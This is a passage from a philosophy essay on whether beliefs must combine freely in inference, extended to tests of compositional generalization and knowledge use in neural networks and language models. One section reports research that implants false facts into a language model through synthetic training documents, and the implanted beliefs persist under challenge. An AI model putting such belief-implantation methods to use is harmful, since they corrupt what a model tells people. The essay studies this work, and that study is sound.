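### Things people know but don't put together

It is harder to decide whether promiscuity is necessary for belief, because people often fail to combine things they clearly believe. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines that Lewis would have pointed across the street for north when he was on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he was on the train, but would have said in either place that the street and the railway were parallel.

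Egan treats Lewis's beliefs about Princeton as fragmented, like an atlas with different maps for different occasions. Lewis acted sensibly on one consistent picture of the town in some places and on a different one in others. Egan argues that he wouldn't have behaved this way if he had a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. Lewis didn't act as though Princeton had an impossible shape, or give up trying to find his way around.

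Another of Egan's examples comes from a friend who was watching a film when the power failed. He decided to check his email and went upstairs to turn on his computer. When nothing happened, he was embarrassed, because he knew that computers need electricity. Egan also describes a woman called Lucille who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the child's name was Gretl.

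Lucille differs from Hess's men, although they too need to be asked the right question. When asked about pupils, one of the men can look at the photographs again and form a new belief. Lucille has nothing to look at, so unless she is guessing, her confident answer must come from something she already remembered.

Norby thinks that talk of fragments only redescribes such cases. If "active" just means that a fragment is guiding what a person does, then saying that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active amounts to saying that they act on it when they act on it. We could say only that a believer will act on the belief in *some* circumstances, but so will someone who merely goes along with the remark about the gold tooth. Egan recognises the related danger that we could "explain" anything an agent does by assigning a different set of beliefs to every little piece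 of behaviour.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, Lewis could have kept his inconsistent beliefs in separate stores, like the mother who suspected her son of smoking marijuana. This would explain his behaviour if psychologists found the stores, but the explanation isn't available to someone who takes beliefs to be mere dispositions. Norby doubts that fragments would match any divisions that psychologists recognise. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even if both sets of facts are in the same memory system. Two beliefs may therefore fail to combine because of what the situation brings to mind, even if they aren't stored separately.

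Whatever fragments are, these cases rule out a strict version of promiscuity, because Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway were beliefs even though he didn't put them together. The cases don't rule out Stich's version, which requires only that a belief *can* combine with almost any other. Each of Lewis's beliefs could have helped him give directions, draw a map or win a bet.

### Saying one thing and doing another

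Sometimes what people say and what they do seem to come from different beliefs. In an example Marley-Payne takes from Schwitzgebel, Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work will be closed. He tells anyone who asks that he will have to go the long way round. The next morning, he sets off for the bridge without allowing any extra time.

If beliefs are the states that people can report, Ben believes only that the bridge is closed. But whatever sends him the old way also combines with other information. Marley-Payne imagines that Ben takes his dry cleaning because the old route passes the cleaner's, and that he changes direction to pass a deli if he fancies a bagel. A habit of turning left at the lights wouldn't explain these choices. It looks more as though Ben has kept his old belief that the bridge is open and can still use it to plan.

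Tennis provides a similar case without the contradiction. In a rally against Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer played three backhands down one side to keep him there, hit two hard shots to the other side, and won the point from the weak return. Marley-Payne argues that this required knowledge of his opponent, the ball and the court, but happened too fast for conscious deliberation. Stich's two marks may not always occur together, then, since information can be well integrated with other information even when its owner can't report it at the time. Stich couldn't explain why they should occur together and had only a hunch that it was no accident.

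Neil Levy uses inference to separate beliefs from the implicit attitudes that lead people who sincerely favour racial equality to treat others unequally. Because these attitudes play a role in only some inferences, he calls them "patchy endorsements" rather than beliefs. Marley-Payne replies that the beliefs people report are patchy too. For example, many people who can spell "deny" can't think of a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y.

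In a published comment on Marley-Payne's paper, Keith Frankish suggests that people have one system for conscious, reflective beliefs and another for the rest, and that a belief needs to be integrated only with others in its own system. This would explain how Ben can have contradictory beliefs for a while, but it also makes the promiscuity requirement much easier to meet. Stich allows that subdoxastic states may lead to one another by inference within a specialised subsystem, so the rules of grammar might count as integrated with one another. Frankish would need some other reason to deny that they are beliefs.

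### How much is enough?

One reply to these examples is that promiscuity comes in degrees. A stored rule of grammar has very few uses, the man's belief about the poison has a great many, and other states could fall in between. Marley-Payne accepts only a weak requirement, on which a belief must combine with enough other beliefs but need not combine with all of them. That requirement still needs an account of what counts as enough.

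Carruthers doesn't think belief requires free inference, and he credits bees with beliefs about nectar. Unlike Evans's rat, a bee can use such a belief for several purposes, but she can't use it to work out whether another bee is lying.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bee has ten beliefs and can combine any two of them, which gives it 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 usable pairs. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs, and if she could combine only 1% of them, she would have about 500,000 usable pairs. She could combine far more pairs than the bee, but a far smaller proportion of her total. Stich's phrase "almost any belief" suggests that the test is the proportion, in which case the bee passes easily. Evans emphasises how many projects a belief can serve, which favours the person.

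We could instead count only the combinations that matter to the creature. The book chapter *Knowledge* presents as a controversial premise that believing something partly involves taking it as given in all relevant inquiries. The bee's belief about nectar would then have to be available when she decides where to fly, but she wouldn't have to use it to catch liars. This seems reasonable for bees but too strict for people. Egan's friend failed to use his belief that computers need electricity as he climbed the stairs, though it was obviously relevant.

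A reply based on competence handles his case better, because it concerns what a belief *can* combine with, even if distraction gets in the way. Helton uses a similar idea to explain how stubborn people can still be capable of revising their beliefs. A fragile glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. Similarly, the friend's belief about computers could have combined with his belief about the power cut, and a brief remark from someone else would have been enough to make him combine them.

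Marley-Payne has two objections to this reply. If Carruthers is right that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, there may be barriers even between the beliefs that people report, and a strict requirement would then imply that people have no beliefs. He also thinks that promiscuity is a plausible requirement only if it concerns what people can ordinarily do, rather than the hidden layout of their minds.

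His first objection is a good reason not to require that *all* beliefs can combine. We can answer the second by tying competence to things that people ordinarily do. Helton counts a state as revisable if the person who has it would revise it in some circumstances while the workings of her mind stayed the same. If we apply this idea to inference, it suggests that we should vary only things like attention, time and reminders. Someone stuck on E-N-Y will usually find the word if we suggest starting with D. No reminder will make r combine with the speaker's belief about Chomsky. We could teach her r from a textbook, but that would give her a new belief, just as asking Hess's men about pupils gives them a new one.

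Without some such limit, the competence reply would count too many states as beliefs. Skidelsky reports that Martin Davies saw this problem for Stich's other mark of belief, access to consciousness. If we say that unconscious beliefs would be conscious if nothing blocked them, we may have to say the same of the rules of grammar. Likewise, if any obstacle to inference can count as a distraction, no state is subdoxastic.

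### Recombination and promiscuity can come apart

A mind that can recombine its concepts into new thoughts may still lack inferential promiscuity, the ability to combine any of its beliefs with any others in inference. Evans himself gives an example.

He imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences such as "John is bald". A speaker might understand these sentences using 100 separate states, one for each sentence, or 20 states, one for each word. Wright explains how we could tell which. If she has 20 states, she should understand new sentences made of familiar words, and if she forgets a name, she should lose all ten sentences that contain it.

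Suppose she has the 20 states. They recombine perfectly, since each works with all ten states of the other kind. But the state that links a name to John does nothing except help her form beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright can't think of any desire that would lead her to use it differently, and says the case is even worse than the rat's.

We can imagine thoughts with the same limitation, which matters because the generality constraint is about thoughts and these states may be only parts of her understanding. Suppose a bird can represent any of 50 foods as being in any of 50 hiding places, which gives it 2,500 possible thoughts. It uses them only to fetch food when it is hungry. If it learns that one of the places floods, it never concludes that the food there will be wet. Evans might deny that states with a single use are thoughts, but he would need his argument about the rat to show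 this, because the bird satisfies the constraint.

A mind could be inferentially promiscuous without meeting the generality constraint. It might be able to think that Ann is home and that Bob is asleep, but not that Bob is home, because each thought is a single unit. Suppose it can also join whole thoughts with "if", "and" and "not". From "Ann is home" and "if Ann is home, Bob is asleep", it concludes that Bob is asleep. With suitable "if" beliefs, it can infer any of its thoughts from any other. Stich's example about Chomsky requires only this kind of inference, since r appears in it only as a whole. The mind still fails the generality constraint because it can recombine whole thoughts but not the people and properties they are about.

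According to Skidelsky, Davies holds that access to consciousness and inferential integration both depend on whether a state has conceptual content. The example of the mind with whole thoughts about Ann and Bob suggests that integration, at least, could exist without reusable concepts. Skidelsky doubts for other reasons that conceptual content provides a principled boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states, and she doesn't think Stich's two marks provide one either.

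Still, a mind without reusable concepts would need many extra beliefs to be promiscuous. From "Ann is home" and "everyone who is home is safe", a person can conclude that Ann is safe, and she can reason the same way about Bob or somebody she met this morning. The mind with whole thoughts would need a separate "if" belief for each of them. To link each of its 100 simplest thoughts directly to every other, it would need 100 × 99 = 9,900 such beliefs. Reusable concepts make most of these beliefs unnecessary, which is a good reason to expect real creatures with highly promiscuous beliefs to have such concepts.

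## Do neural networks recombine what they have learned?

Reusable parts would save a neural network as much storage as they save an animal, but engineers don't usually build them in. A network starts with random connection strengths, and training adjusts them until its outputs are right. To find out whether it has learned parts that recombine, researchers train it on some combinations and test it on others it hasn't seen.

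Suppose a network learns to obey "walk", "walk twice", "run", "run twice" and "jump", and the experimenter then asks it to "jump twice". If it has learned separate words and a rule for "twice", it will jump twice. If it has learned whole commands, like the person with the phrase book, it hasn't learned this one. The experimenter has to leave "jump twice" out of training, because a network that had already met it could get it right either way.

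In *Generalization without systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni ran tests of this kind with SCAN, a small artificial language in which "walk twice" means WALK WALK. Their recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, did well when the test commands differed only slightly from the training commands, but failed badly when they had to combine a newly learned verb with other words.

The transformer, a newer design used in today's language models, didn't solve the problem by itself. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested one on SCAN. With ordinary training, it made no errors on commands like those it had practised. But when "jump" had appeared only on its own in training, it failed on 99% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

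### Fep, blicket and kiki

The main experiment in the 2023 *Nature* paper used an invented language, so that neither people nor networks could have learned the words beforehand. Some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | One disc each, of different colours | "dax" gives red |
| fep | Repeat the disc before it three times | "dax fep" gives red, red, red |
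| blicket | Put the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it | "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green |
| kiki | Swap what comes before it with what comes after it | "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red |

Someone who has worked this out can also interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug". "Kiki" applies last and swaps "green, red, green" with "blue", so the answer is "blue, green, red, green".

Twenty-five people, recruited online, studied 14 examples and then worked out the discs for 10 new strings. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. "Zup" had appeared only on its own, much like "jump" in SCAN. People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. Someone choosing at random from the six available colours would get even a two-disc answer right only once in 36 attempts on average. In about a quarter of the mistakes, people treated every word as the name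 of one disc, which would give two discs for "dax fep" instead of three. In other mistakes, they kept the discs in the order of the words when "kiki" required a swap.

Lake and Baroni trained their transformer on 100,000 small grammars, each with four disc words and three operations. "Fep" might mean a blue disc in one grammar and an instruction to repeat something five times in another, so memorizing its meaning would not help. The network instead had to learn how to work out the meaning of any word from the accompanying examples, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, Lake and Baroni held the network's connections fixed and gave it the grammar that people had seen, which they had excluded from training.

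The best of ten training runs got every string right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers according to the probabilities the network assigned them, 82.4% were right, which is very close to the human figure. An average run got about 93% of the strings right, according to the paper's supplement. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-style mistakes into its training answers, at about the rate that people made them.

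A similar kind of practice reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands from 99% to 0.22%. But the network still failed on every command that required a longer output than any in training, and on every sentence with one of three new structures in COGS, a test in which networks turn English sentences into logical formulas.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. They also said that their method doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalization the network hasn't practised, and that nobody had yet tried it on the full complexity of natural language. Whether they met the challenge depends partly on how much these limits matter.

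### A hundred new strings

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one of Lake and Baroni's publicly released networks, a version trained only on right answers, which they chose because it generalized best. They kept the grammar and the examples the same, generated 100 new strings, and tested the network on each string with every assignment of words to colours and operations. The network got 51 of the strings right under every assignment, 24 under some assignments, and 25 under none.

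One of the strings it often got wrong has the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", with English words in place of "blicket", "kiki" and "fep", and with yellow as the colour that had appeared only on its own. The right answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. The network had passed a very similar item in the original study, "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice". But the answer to that one is six yellow discs, which look the same in any order, so a network could muddle the order and still be right. (Another item in the original study had the same form and three different colours, so Lake and Baroni had checked the order at least once.)

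The network's accuracy on the new string depended on which colour had appeared only by itself in the examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote to Lake about this result, he suggested shuffling the examples in case their order was the cause.

| Colour shown only on its own | Right, examples in original order | Right, examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
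| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Average | 46% | 64% |

Goodale and Mascarenhas also give higher figures for this string, "at most 70%" in the original order and "at most 86%" when shuffled, which count a second answer as correct. This answer applies "surround" to everything after it, so all the yellow discs end up between two red ones. In the examples, "surround" only applies to single discs, so this isn't the intended reading, but a reasonable person might make the same mistake. At least 30% of the answers in the original order, and at least 14% when shuffled, still fit neither reading.

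The network also had trouble with new numbers of repetitions. In its training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with other numbers and found that the network could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or once. The failure at nine is understandable, since the network had never had to produce more than eight discs. But repeating a disc once only requires giving that disc, and that answer was already among the network's examples.

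They then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, trained on shorter and longer rules but none of length four, couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. People who had learned words for "three times" and "five times" would presumably find "four times" easy.

This seems to contradict Lake and Baroni, who reported that their networks learned 26 rules absent from the training with over 99% accuracy. But all 26 rules arranged discs in patterns of eight, a length included in the training, and the networks failed when the length was new.

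Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found failures even on the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking their networks. On the three worst grammars, the network they tested got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. On the worst, the network confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". Only one example contained "twice". It came after "thrice", and the result was six discs. If both words had meant "three times", the result would have been nine discs, so the example was enough to tell them apart.

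These are the worst cases, and an average run got about 95% of the answers right overall. But Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 grammars used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training under other names. Some of the network's successes may have come from recognising a familiar combination and working out which word went with which operation, which requires less recombination than the overall score suggests.

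### People make mistakes too

Lake and Baroni don't seem to have published a reply to Goodale and Mascarenhas. Lake's more recent views appear in Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which came out before the 2026 re-test. They argue that we should judge networks by the standards we apply to people, who are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks are still less compositional than people, but say the gap is smaller than ever.

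The disc experiment partly supports them. If people get a fifth of the answers wrong, a network can't fail the test merely by making mistakes. A theory that predicted perfect answers would also be a bad theory of how people do the task.

The kind of mistake matters more. Someone who treats every word as the name of one disc has misunderstood the language, but applies the misunderstanding consistently. Woydt and colleagues think that consistent mistakes like this are compatible with being systematic, but erratic ones are not. A network that succeeds in applying "thrice" to a green disc much more often than to a yellow one makes erratic mistakes, because the colours are interchangeable in this language.

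But nobody has tested people on the new strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that people might do as badly as the network, though they strongly doubt it. The original experiment can't settle this, since each person saw only one assignment of words to colours. A better comparison would give the same person several versions of the string, with a different colour held out each time. If people also did much worse with yellow, it would be unfair to count the network's poor performance against it.

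The network's defenders could also say that it has the ability but doesn't always show it. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this distinction for people. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may react oddly to a sentence about him, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't understand it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, the network's average rose from 46% to 64%, so part of the problem was how they had presented the task. But it still got only 41% right with yellow. A person who slips can often correct the answer when asked to check it, whereas this network answers without checking. Woydt and colleagues think this is a serious weakness in how Lake and Baroni trained it.

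Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, go further and doubt that natural language follows strict rules. A person who learns a new verb doesn't automatically know what it means with "twice", because "think twice" means to hesitate and "work twice as hard" doesn't mean to work on two occasions. Likewise, colour words don't always keep their usual meaning, since green tea is more yellow than green and Cambridge blue is green. A language model that doesn't treat "twice" the same way with every verb may therefore be using English as people do.

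This is a good reason to be careful with tests that turn English sentences into logic. It doesn't apply to the disc network, because "fep" has no idioms and nothing in its examples suggests that it works differently with yellow.

### Why variety helps

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that small changes to the mixture of training rules made a large difference. In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) tried to measure what in the training data makes networks recombine what they have learned. They trained small transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks from scratch on a version of SCAN with eight verbs and, despite the title, didn't test large language models.

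Each command had two halves, as in "run twice and jump". In training, "jump" never appeared in the first half of a command joined by "and". In the test it always did. Wold and colleagues varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the second half, and measured this by its entropy. If each verb v appears there with probability p(v), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The entropy is zero if we always know which verb is coming, and highest if every verb is equally likely.

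| Verbs in the second half during training | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Always "jump" | 0 bits |
| "Jump" and one other verb, equally often | 1 bit |
| "Jump" half the time, the other seven equally often in the rest | 2.4 bits |
| All eight equally often | 3 bits |

All three kinds of network did poorly at 1 bit of entropy and better as the entropy rose. When all the verbs could appear in the second half and only their frequencies varied, the transformer got close to 100% at 2 bits. When the second half used only four verbs, equally often, the entropy was also 2 bits, but the transformer got only about 80%. So the number of different verbs matters as well as the entropy.

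A likely explanation is that if "jump" almost always fills the second half, a network can learn it as part of how commands end. If any verb might appear there, the network does better to learn the second half as a slot that different verbs can fill, and it can then put "jump" in the first half too. If "and" were the only joining word and always came with "jump", even an ideal learner could not tell from the data which part of the meaning belonged to which word.

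Training on 6,000 different commands was no better than training on 3,000 with the same entropy, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. But even the largest had only a few million adjustable connections, so we can't infer from this what happens in language models with billions. Wold and colleagues also tried a network designed to treat all verbs alike. It solved the task at every level of entropy, so the task was solvable even where the ordinary networks failed.

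People in the disc experiment saw "zup" only on its own and could still use it with the operations. They had already used language for decades, though, so the result doesn't show that they needed less variety than a network. Lake and Baroni say they were trying to model adults' skills, not how children acquire them, and that practising on thousands of related grammars isn't a realistic account of childhood. They suggest that children may get better at combining words through more ordinary practice.

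### Who is clever inside a language model?

In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the disc task to GPT-4, the strongest model they had access to. Its best average score was 58%, which fell to 14% when they put the examples in random order. They also gave it little room to write out its reasoning before it answered. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are weak evidence about current ones, and a model that reasons at length before it answers can check its guesses against the examples.

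It is also hard to know which combinations are new to a large language model. Griffiths and colleagues mention a model that wrote a proof, in Shakespearean verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Its training data probably contained few such poems, if any, but nobody deliberately excluded them. Researchers could compare the output of GPT-2, a much older model, with its training data. About 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared, and its new sentences generally obeyed the rules of grammar. This is good evidence that GPT-2 recombined grammatical patterns, though it doesn't show that the model understood the sentences.

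Another approach is to look for recombinable parts inside the model. To understand "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a model has to represent who helped whom and which of them is clever. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Smolensky's tensor products, which combine words with roles, were an early proposal for how a network could solve it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, (2026) tested whether language models develop something similar without being designed to.

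Researchers first record the vectors that a model produces for many inputs. They then fit an equation like Smolensky's to those vectors, with one vector for each word and one for each role. They replace the model's vectors with the equation's output and check whether the model still behaves the same way. If it does, the equation must have captured most of what the model was using.

McCoy and colleagues found this structure in seven models whose internals are public: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. They studied GPT-OSS most closely, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Replacing the vectors left its behaviour largely unchanged. When they edited the vectors to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

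The editing experiment is the best answer so far to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of such a sum can't cause anything. If changing the part for a word's role changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect, it is hard to deny that the part has effects, even if no single number in the vector stands for it.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. If the model had a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role, the equation could not have predicted the missing one. But this doesn't show that the model can handle combinations absent from its training data, because that data presumably included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

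The oldest of the seven models was released in 2019 and several were released in 2025, so this kind of structure isn't confined to recent models. The finding doesn't show whether newer models recombine more reliably, which would require comparing how often each one fails. McCoy and colleagues also didn't examine the most capable commercial models, whose internals aren't public.

### Does the architecture have to explain it?

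Even if a future network passed every test of recombination, Goodale and Mascarenhas would not consider Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge met. They point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could *behave* systematically, but asked why minds don't have gaps. Lake and Baroni mostly report what their network does, and don't explain why its training should guarantee that no gaps appear.

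Researchers disagree about what would make language models compositional enough. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 79 specialists in language technology, in which 87% thought language models weren't compositional enough and 39% thought explicit symbolic rules were necessary. Apparently, many of those who saw a problem thought something other than explicit rules might solve it.

A network's training, rather than its original design, may explain why it is systematic. If varied data makes it easier for a network to learn slots and fillers than whole sentences, then networks with enough varied training will tend to become systematic. Wold and colleagues' results fit the first half of this explanation, and McCoy and colleagues found structures that fit the second. A similar explanation might work for people, because every child hears names and verbs in many combinations.

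Goodale and Mascarenhas could reply that this makes systematicity depend on luck. A child who heard "Bill" only at the ends of sentences might grow up unable to understand a sentence that began with it, and as far as we know this never happens. The reply has some force, since Wold's networks fail in a similar way when the data is too uniform. But a child who rarely heard "Bill" at the start of a sentence would still hear hundreds of other names there. We would need to know how much variety a learner needs, and whether children need less than networks do.

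Their conclusion about current networks in general is also too strong. They say that networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain how systematicity could be a basic feature of minds. Their experiments support the first claim for Lake and Baroni's network, which has about 1.4 million adjustable connections and a vocabulary of eight words. They didn't test a large language model themselves, and their main evidence about one is GPT-4's score from 2023.

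The failures with yellow may not even count against the view that this network has reusable parts. The network might have a separate part for each colour but have learned a poor one for yellow. That part would then cause trouble wherever it was used, like the railway station's damaged recording of "Leeds". If yellow caused trouble in this string but not in others like it, that would suggest the network had learned whole patterns. The method that McCoy and colleagues used on language models could help to distinguish these two possibilities by showing whether the network represents yellow in the same way wherever it occurs.

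For someone like Dennett, who thinks predictable behaviour is enough for belief, erratic answers matter in themselves, because they make it harder to predict what the network will do by assuming it understands "thrice". A realist like Carruthers will care more about what is inside the network, so for him the editing experiment is stronger evidence than any score on the disc task.

Even if networks turn out to have role-filler structure, people will disagree about what that means. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say that such a network is only a way of running a Classical mind. Griffiths and colleagues think that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds approximate a solution. A network's errors would show which description fits better. There is little reason to resist Fodor and Pylyshyn's description if an equation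 made of parts and roles predicts everything the network does, including its errors, but if the equation predicts only the right answers, the network is doing something that the symbols leave out.

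## Do language models use what they know across tasks?

A thinker with reusable concepts can still leave its beliefs unconnected, like the imaginary bird that never concluded that food in a flooded hiding place would be wet. Researchers can test a language model for this by teaching it a new claim and then asking about something that depends on the claim, without mentioning it. Suppose they teach it the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. If the model can use this information freely, its advice about preventing burns in commercial kitchens and its estimate of how long a bakery's ovens will last should both change.

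The result can depend on whether the fact is stored in the strengths of the network's connections, through training, or given in the prompt, the text the model is responding to. It also matters whether the model writes out intermediate steps. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a single pass through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. The model may have to complete an inference within one pass, but if it writes out steps, they become part of the text it is responding to.

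### Who directed the film?

An early result suggested that models could use stored facts only in very limited ways. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. In one set of facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. They then asked the model questions in both orders.

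| Order in training | Right when the question kept the order | Right when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had always seen a name before its description and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Using larger models, adding more facts, and including examples of other facts in both orders made no difference. Yet GPT-4 could easily infer that B is A when its prompt stated that A is B. So the difficulty was in retrieving the stored fact in the reverse order, rather than in the logic.

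Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted an answer as right if it came up once in ten tries. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. People would also do worse in this direction. Many film fans who could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer could not identify him from her name alone. But someone who learned yesterday that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film could probably say today who directed it.

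The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one set of reversed questions for GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which was trained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem persists even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, gave much better results. But a model trained on a fact in both directions no longer has to infer one version from the other, so its success isn't evidence of inferential promiscuity.

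### Hot ovens and strange gravity

Engineers can also try to replace a fact a model has learned by altering only the connections that seem to store it. Early studies of these edits mostly checked whether the model repeated the new fact or drew simple logical conclusions from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more distant consequences in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a version of Llama with 70 billion adjustable connections. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

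They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive statement of the fact in the prompt. The second edited the model's connections directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, including news articles and textbooks written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The team then gave each model three kinds of indirect test. For the cake fact, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety in bakery kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

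Direct editing did badly, often changing one aspect or consequence of the fact and leaving the others as they were. The prompt and the documents both did well, except with absurd facts in practical tasks. A model that had learned the new law of gravity from documents even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

The team challenged each model by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles. The prompted model often went back to the truth, while the document-trained model usually kept to the false claim and tended to do so even through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Like the detective who only supposed that the gardener was guilty, the prompted model could draw conclusions from the claim but often gave it up when the question became what was actually true.

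It is less clear that holding on to a fact when challenged is a sign of belief. Slocum and colleagues treat it as one, but a model that no argument could persuade would fail Helton's test of revisability. We would want a believer to keep the fact when merely told to think again, but to give it up when it sees a good reason to.

Correct answers to the indirect questions may also come from training documents rather than inference. The team based its artificial documents on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and this description included some of the fact's implications. A model that recommended thicker oven gloves might have worked this out from the temperature, or it might have trained on a document about thicker gloves. The team found that a varied set of documents spread a fact much better than rewordings of the description did, which fits either explanation.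 A stricter test would involve choosing some consequences in advance and removing every document that mentions them.

### Two steps in one pass

Questions that require exactly two facts make it easier to see where inference fails. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas can name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Texas links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

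Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied such questions in a small transformer with eight layers. They invented the entities and relations, so the network could learn about them only from its training. They trained it on every individual fact, but on two-step questions that used only some of those facts, and then tested it on new two-step questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
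|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step practice | Used in two-step practice | Eventually perfect |
| Learned only by itself | Used in two-step practice | Improved late in training |
| Used in two-step practice | Learned only by itself | Near chance |
| Learned only by itself | Learned only by itself | Near chance |

The network had learned all the single facts almost perfectly, but it couldn't use some of them as the second step of a two-step question. Zhang and colleagues traced the difficulty to the order of the layers. On a two-step question, the network had identified the linking entity by about the fifth layer and needed to look up the second fact in the layers above. But when it learned a fact in isolation, its lower layers did the lookup, and the upper layers only had to turn the result into an output. The upper layers therefore had no way to retrieve the second fact once the linking entity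 had been identified.

The team checked this by training the upper layers on single facts in the form the layers would receive them during a two-step question. The network then did much better, without further training on two-step questions. The team also built a version that sends its input through the same layers twice, so it can look up the same facts in the second step as in the first. This version succeeded on all four kinds of question.

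Language models don't always combine facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with up to 8 billion adjustable connections, trained on a trillion tokens of general text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to someone in the first group who was born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None of them reliably did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result is better evidence that the ability takes a lot of training than that language models lack it.

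### Swapping Texas for California

Commercial models can answer many two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", but they might have memorized the answers. Many web pages mention both Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to find out whether it used Texas as an intermediate step.

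The researchers first built a more readable substitute for the network from units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or state capitals. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this account, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain.

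But the model also had such a link, which worked alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where the method had worked. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can combine stored facts in a single pass, but not how often it does.

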